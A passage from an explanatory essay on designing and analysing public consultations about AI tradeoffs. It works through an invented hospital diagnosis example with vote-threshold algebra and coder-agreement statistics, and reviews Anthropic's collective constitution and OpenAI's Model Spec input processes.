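The proportion of participants who could define a hallucination, a false answer that a language model invents, rose from 38% to 55%. But only 13% could say afterwards what kind of data such models use, hardly more than before, and the proportion who knew how models learn rose only from 40% to 47%. If a weekend-style forum leaves people unsure how AI works, organisers can't expect a short briefing to prepare them to predict what engineers will achieve, and will need a technical witness for that.

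### When someone says that technology will solve it

If a juror says, "They'll have fixed the explanations in a couple of years," the facilitator can ask by when the juror expects the fix, what happens until then, and what the juror would choose if it didn't happen. The facilitator shouldn't treat the prediction as a mistake, since it may be right.

The first question turns a hope into a forecast that others can examine. If the juror says 2029, the facilitator can point out that the hospital will have been using the system for about two years by then. The second draws attention to the patients in those years. If the hospital treats 600 people with suspected strokes a year, choosing C would leave 1,200 people without an explanation for their diagnosis over those two years, but it would also produce about 240 more correct diagnoses than A. The facilitator should give both figures, because mentioning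 only the missing explanations would push the juror towards A.

The third question asks jurors to make the choice that their forecast let them avoid. Some will repeat that the advance is coming. The facilitator can explain that they can answer and still keep their forecast, and that the jury's report will include both. If that fails, it may help to ask whether a long enough delay in the advance would change their mind, much as asking for counterexamples led people to reconsider values they had called absolute. A juror who still refuses may object to the choice itself. The facilitator should then write down the reason and move on.

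Everyone should be asked these questions, including jurors who expect that C will always be opaque or that A will become more accurate. If the facilitator challenges only the optimists, the others may conclude that optimism is the wrong answer. At two minutes per person, this takes 36 minutes with 18 jurors, or 12 if they split into three groups. Software moderated the discussions in the Stanford forums and could ask every group the questions in the same words, but it might not seem neutral. In the forum on glasses, 20% of participants agreed that the platform sometimes tried to influence their group's opinions.

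The technical witness should answer the first two questions as well, giving a probability for a particular date and explaining what engineers have tried and what still doesn't work. "There is perhaps a 30% chance of explanations that pass an independent test by 2029" is more useful than "researchers are making rapid progress." The witness can also describe what the hospital could do in the meantime, such as having a second doctor review each diagnosis, and what that would cost. But the witness shouldn't say whether the wait is worth it, because that depends on the jurors' values.

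If one witness says 30% and another 70%, the facilitator should ask whether they disagree about the technology or are counting different things. One may count any explanation, for example, while the other counts only accurate ones. If they still disagree, the facilitator shouldn't simply tell jurors to assume 50%. Jurors can instead say what they would choose under each forecast, and a juror who gives the same answer both times doesn't need to decide which witness is right.

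## Reading and reporting the answers

A juror who chooses system C whether or not its explanations arrive has shown their priorities fairly clearly. For other votes, the analyst has to work out how much reflects the juror's values and how much a forecast. Simple algebra helps if organisers asked for probabilities as well as choices. The algebra here uses the invented hospital figures, and no experiment has tested it on real votes about AI. The real cases discussed later come from AI companies that asked the public how chatbots should behave, and they show what such consultations record.

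### What a vote reveals at each level of belief

Let p be the chance, from 0 to 1, that a voter gives to C having good explanations, worth 0.9 on the scale. The voter then expects explanations worth 0.9p on average, and w is still the weight on accuracy:

A: 1 − 0.25w

C: 0.95w + 0.9p(1 − w)

C is the better choice when 0.95w + 0.9p − 0.9pw is greater than 1 − 0.25w. Collecting the terms that contain w gives w(1.2 − 0.9p) > 1 − 0.9p, or

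w > (1 − 0.9p)/(1.2 − 0.9p)

This gives the thresholds from the original example, 0.83 at p = 0 and 0.33 at p = 1. Suppose 100 people vote for C and hold three different beliefs.

| Believed chance of good explanations | Votes for C | What each vote implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | w is above 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 30 | w is above 0.73 |
| 1 | 30 | w is above 0.33 |

Only 40 of the 100 votes show a weight on accuracy above 0.83, so a newspaper would be overstating the result if it reported that 100 people put accuracy far ahead of explanation. Some of the other 60 people may care just as much about accuracy, but we can't tell from their votes.

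The threshold drops by only 0.10 as p rises from 0 to 0.5, but by 0.40 as p rises from 0.5 to 1. Mild optimism therefore makes the usual reading of a vote only slightly less accurate, and an analyst who is short of time should look first for people who treat the advance as certain.

When someone votes for A, the same formula gives an upper limit on their weight. A person who is certain of the explanations and still chooses A must have a weight below 0.33, so they care more than twice as much about explanation as about accuracy. A doubter who chooses A could have any weight below 0.83. The most informative votes come from doubters who choose C and optimists who choose A.

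The threshold also depends on when the voter expects explanations to arrive. A voter who is certain they will arrive three years into a five-year contract expects the hospital to have them for two of the five years. That is equivalent to p = 0.4, and the threshold is 0.76. If the voter thinks there is only an even chance that they will arrive then, p is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.80.

Most people will also be unsure of the date. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that explanations arrive within two years and a 60% chance that they arrive within five. That leaves a 30% chance that they arrive between years two and five. If arrival is equally likely at any time within each period, explanations in the first period arrive after one year on average, with 80% of the contract left. Those in the second arrive after three and a half years on average, with 30% left. So p is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or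 0.33, and the threshold is 0.78. An analyst who used 0.6 for p would get a threshold of 0.70.

### What the formula leaves out

Owen gave C a 90% chance of explaining itself by June 2027 and a 95% chance by the end of the contract. Even if p is 0.95, the threshold is 0.42 and Owen's weight on accuracy is only 0.4, so by the formula he should have chosen A. He would have to be more than 96% sure for the formula to favor C. Perhaps he treats 90% as practically certain, or picked a round number. An analyst who set p at 0.9 would infer from his choice of C that his weight on accuracy is above 0.49, when he actually cares more about explanation than accuracy. It is safer to report thresholds as rough bands than to two decimal places.

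The formula also doesn't account for protected values. A person who would never accept an unexplained diagnosis has no weight to estimate, but if they expect no advance, their vote for A looks the same as a vote from someone with a weight of 0.8.

Some people may adjust their stated beliefs to justify a vote. Suppose a woman chooses C only for its accuracy and expects no explanations, but says 90% when asked afterwards because she doesn't want to seem indifferent to patients. The analyst will then put her threshold at 0.49 when it should be 0.83, and underestimate how much she cares about accuracy. Cameron and colleagues' correction for the health survey had the same weakness.

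Choices can also be unstable. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 1,649 US adults ten dilemmas about how an AI system should respond to a user. Each dilemma set two of five values against each other: safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Participants saw every dilemma twice, with the order of the options reversed, and chose the same value both times in 79% of cases on average. They spent about nine seconds longer on the dilemmas where they switched, which Mitic and colleagues interpret as a sign of near-indifference. Someone close to the threshold who chose C once could easily have chosen differently.

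Mitic and colleagues calculated each person's value weights from the choices that stayed the same. Each value appears in four of the ten pairs, so a participant who answers consistently and always chooses autonomy gets a weight of 0.4 for it, even if nothing could persuade them to give it up. These weights can't be compared directly with w in the hospital example. They also depend on participants' factual beliefs. In one dilemma, a user with few savings wants help resigning after a bad day, and the option that favours autonomy carries the risk that the user will regret resigning. A participant who thinks regret is unlikely may choose that option without especially valuing autonomy.

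### Coding what people say

Written reasons and transcripts can show why someone holds a belief, or that they reject the question. Analysts can label the relevant remarks with four codes.

| Code | What the speaker does | Invented remark | How to treat the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Predicts that technology will or won't improve | "C will be explaining itself by next summer" | Record the date and probability, and use them in the formula |
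| Hope | Wishes for an improvement without predicting it | "I'd love it if C could tell us why" | Take it at face value unless the speaker also relies on the improvement |
| Third option | Proposes another way to avoid the choice now | "Get a second doctor to check every scan" | Ask witnesses whether it would work |
| Refusal | Calls the exchange itself wrong | "Nobody should be treated for reasons no one can give" | Report the objection and don't convert it into a weight |

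Coders should label each remark rather than each person, since one person may make several kinds of remark. "They'll fix it, and if they don't we can hire more doctors" contains both a forecast and a third option. Coders should also label what was said without guessing at motives. "Surely they'll sort that out" counts as a forecast even if it sounds like wishful thinking. The Manchester jurors' remark that nobody could improve system C's results also counts, as a forecast of no progress. "AI is moving so fast" is too vague to count, because the speaker hasn't said that C will become explainable. Doubts about C's accuracy need a separate label because they concern the system as it is now.

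*What 81,000 people want from AI* reports a similar exercise by Anthropic, whose Claude model interviewed 80,508 of its users in December 2025. Other versions of Claude then sorted the benefits and harms that people mentioned by whether they had experienced them or only anticipated them. Half of the users mentioned saving time, 37% from experience and 13% in anticipation. Economic displacement came up in 18% of interviews, 4% from experience and 14% in anticipation.

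Anticipation can be a forecast or a hope, so a consultation about tradeoffs would have to divide that category further. The interviewer also asked what AI would do for people if they could "wave a magic wand." This is a good way to learn what people hope for, but it gives no reason to think they expect it to happen. About 11% of users raised no concerns about AI. Some of them saw it as a neutral tool, and others were confident that people could solve any problems by adapting. That confidence resembles an assumed advance, though it may rely more on changes in society than in technology.

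Two people should code the remarks independently before anyone counts them. Suppose they read 200 remarks to decide which ones are forecasts. Each marks 40, and they agree on 25 of these. They also agree that 145 remarks are not forecasts, so they agree on 170 out of 200, or 85%. But two people who each marked 40 remarks at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). A common measure called Cohen's kappa gives the share of the possible improvement over chance that the coders achieved:

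(0.85 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.53

Many researchers look for a kappa of at least 0.7. Here the coders agree on fewer than half of the 55 remarks that either of them marked, so they should tighten the definition and code a new set of remarks. They can settle the remaining differences by discussion, but should publish the kappa from before the discussion, since afterwards they will agree on everything. If an AI model does the coding, people should check a sample of its labels in the same way.

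### Signs that a consensus rests on expectations

Suppose 72 of 100 people choose C, including 56 of the 60 who think good explanations are likely and 16 of the 40 who think they are unlikely. If the two groups have the same priorities, support for C would fall from 72% to about 40% if everyone thought good explanations were unlikely. But the groups may have different priorities, or some of C's supporters may have raised their estimates to fit their choice. Conditional questions give stronger evidence because each person answers for both situations.

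One large survey allows this kind of comparison with beliefs about present technology. Anthropic (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans, conducted in November and December 2025. Respondents judged how well AI could do each of 14 work tasks today and how much AI involvement they wanted in each task in their own job. They were more willing to accept AI for the tasks they thought it did well. Three-quarters thought AI was at least as good as people at research, compared with 44% for service and support. Some of the apparent resistance to AI in customer service may therefore be doubt about its abilities, and could weaken as those abilities improve. But nearly half wanted no AI involvement even in the tasks where they rated it most highly, so capability isn't their only concern.

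Broad agreement with an abstract principle is another reason for suspicion. Most people agree that AI should be helpful or respect autonomy, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that they may never have seriously considered these principles. The paper suggests checking whether people give the same answer to equivalent wordings, such as "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users." Organisers who suspect that respondents are assuming a technical advance could instead ask half of them whether a hospital's system should explain its diagnoses, and the other half whether it should do so even if more diagnoses are wrong. Much lower agreement in the second group would mean that many people had supported explanations on the assumption that they would not lead to more wrong diagnoses.

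### What to publish

Organisers should publish choices, beliefs and objections together. For an invented survey of 160 people, the summary might read:

> One hundred people chose system C and 60 chose system A. Of those who chose C, 40 expected no explanations during the contract, 30 thought there was an even chance of good explanations from the start, and 30 were certain of them. Fourteen people said the choice was unnecessary. Most of them wanted a second doctor to check every scan, which the hospital estimates would cost £400,000 a year. The hospital should not rely on this result after 1 March 2032. It should consult people again sooner if C's explanations pass an independent test, if another system explains every diagnosis and is right for at least 90 of every 100 patients, or if C proves right for fewer than 90 of every 100 patients in this hospital.

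The result can also stop being valid if an expected advance doesn't arrive. If the 30 people who were certain that explanations would come had known otherwise and all chosen A, A would have won by 90 votes to 70. By the time they find out, the hospital will have signed the contract. Organisers should therefore publish the breakdown before the purchase, while the hospital can still negotiate a shorter contract or a right to cancel.

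A jury's report should also explain how the jury reached its result. *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation* (2026) has a checklist that covers whether individuals or the whole group changed their positions, and whether participants consider the resulting agreement or disagreement legitimate. It distinguishes consensus from compromise and from accepting that others differ. Marta and Owen could both sign a recommendation to buy C, but only Marta would still agree with it if the explanations never arrived.

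### Anthropic's public constitution

These standards matter more as developers use public opinion to shape their products, because a misread answer can end up in the rules a chatbot learns to follow. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that AI researchers, companies and governments increasingly rely on surveys, and that poorly designed ones may fail to serve their purpose.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). A constitution here is a list of written principles that developers use to train a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the process. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements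 and can add their own. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, choosing "agree," "disagree" or "pass/unsure," and proposed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after moderation.

Polis divided participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the organisers multiplied the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, for example, the score would be 0.72, just below the eventual cut-off of 0.723. The organisers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. They merged duplicates, reworded the statements as instructions and trained a model on them.

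Huang and colleagues do not report asking participants what they expected AI to become capable of. Participants voted on each statement separately, and the organisers acknowledge that they left tradeoffs between principles to the model. One principle in the public constitution discourages the model from giving information unless it is highly confident that the information is valid. Participants also wanted the model to help people with their questions. When the model is unsure of an answer, it can't fully do both. A participant could have supported both principles without noticing the conflict, either because they expected chatbots to become reliable or because they hadn't thought about it.

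Huang and colleagues found little polarisation and suggest that public participation could help to overcome partisan divides. Their data show that people agreed on many separate statements, but can't show that they would still agree if following one principle meant breaking another.

Moderation also removed some evidence of what people expected. The organisers deleted the statements that an AI should report illegal activity and keep up with current events, because training on a constitution couldn't give the model those abilities. That was reasonable for building a model in 2023, but the people who wrote them may have thought that chatbots could already do these things or soon would. An analyst studying expectations would have kept the statements in a separate file. Many chatbots can now search the web for news, so the second request was reasonable.

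Anthropic has since written a new constitution, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which credits Anthropic staff, several Claude models and external reviewers. The company has also held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and hopes these discussions may inform the constitution. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company wants to use the meetings partly to share what it knows about AI development and what effects it expects. This could make participants' forecasts better informed, but it could also bring them closer to the company's. Organisers could measure any shift by asking participants for forecasts before and after the company presents its own.

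### OpenAI's input on the Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts. For every prompt, they ranked four possible responses and explained their ranking. According to a follow-up by OpenAI, they also rated criteria for a good response from −10 to 10, with numbers further from zero showing that they cared more.

OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Where the rankings differed, researchers and AI models drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. The researchers found the fully automated method could miss subtle points, such as how much importance participants would attach to indirect signs of suicidal intent. They did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected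 what they had meant.

Ranking whole responses forces more of a choice than voting on separate principles, because only one response can come first. Even so, OpenAI acknowledges that people judged behaviour "in isolation," and gives the example of judging erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. One participant might have approved of erotica on the assumption that the chatbot could tell adults from children, while another might have accepted that some children would see it. Both would have given the same ranking, and no step that OpenAI describes would have distinguished them.

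OpenAI's reviewers considered technical limits after the public had answered, including whether a model could reliably infer a user's intent. The company therefore made the tradeoff itself, using its own view of what the technology could do. Participants could have been asked in a follow-up question whether they would still approve if the chatbot mistook one child in 20 for an adult.

In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), an academic survey, 51 people compared two AI constitutions, said which they preferred for themselves and which for governing AI for the US population, and explained each choice. Organisers could add a similar pair of questions about capability, one about current models and one about models that reliably recognise children.

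Any such result will need to state the conditions under which it lapses. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that the Model Spec changes partly to keep up with models' growing capabilities, and named collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms it is investing in. If a rule is strict only because models can't yet recognise children, the Spec could say so and name the test that would prompt a review of the rule. OpenAI has also released its 2025 dataset, so researchers could code participants' written reasons for forecasts and refusals without running a new survey. They would find only the assumptions that people wrote down.
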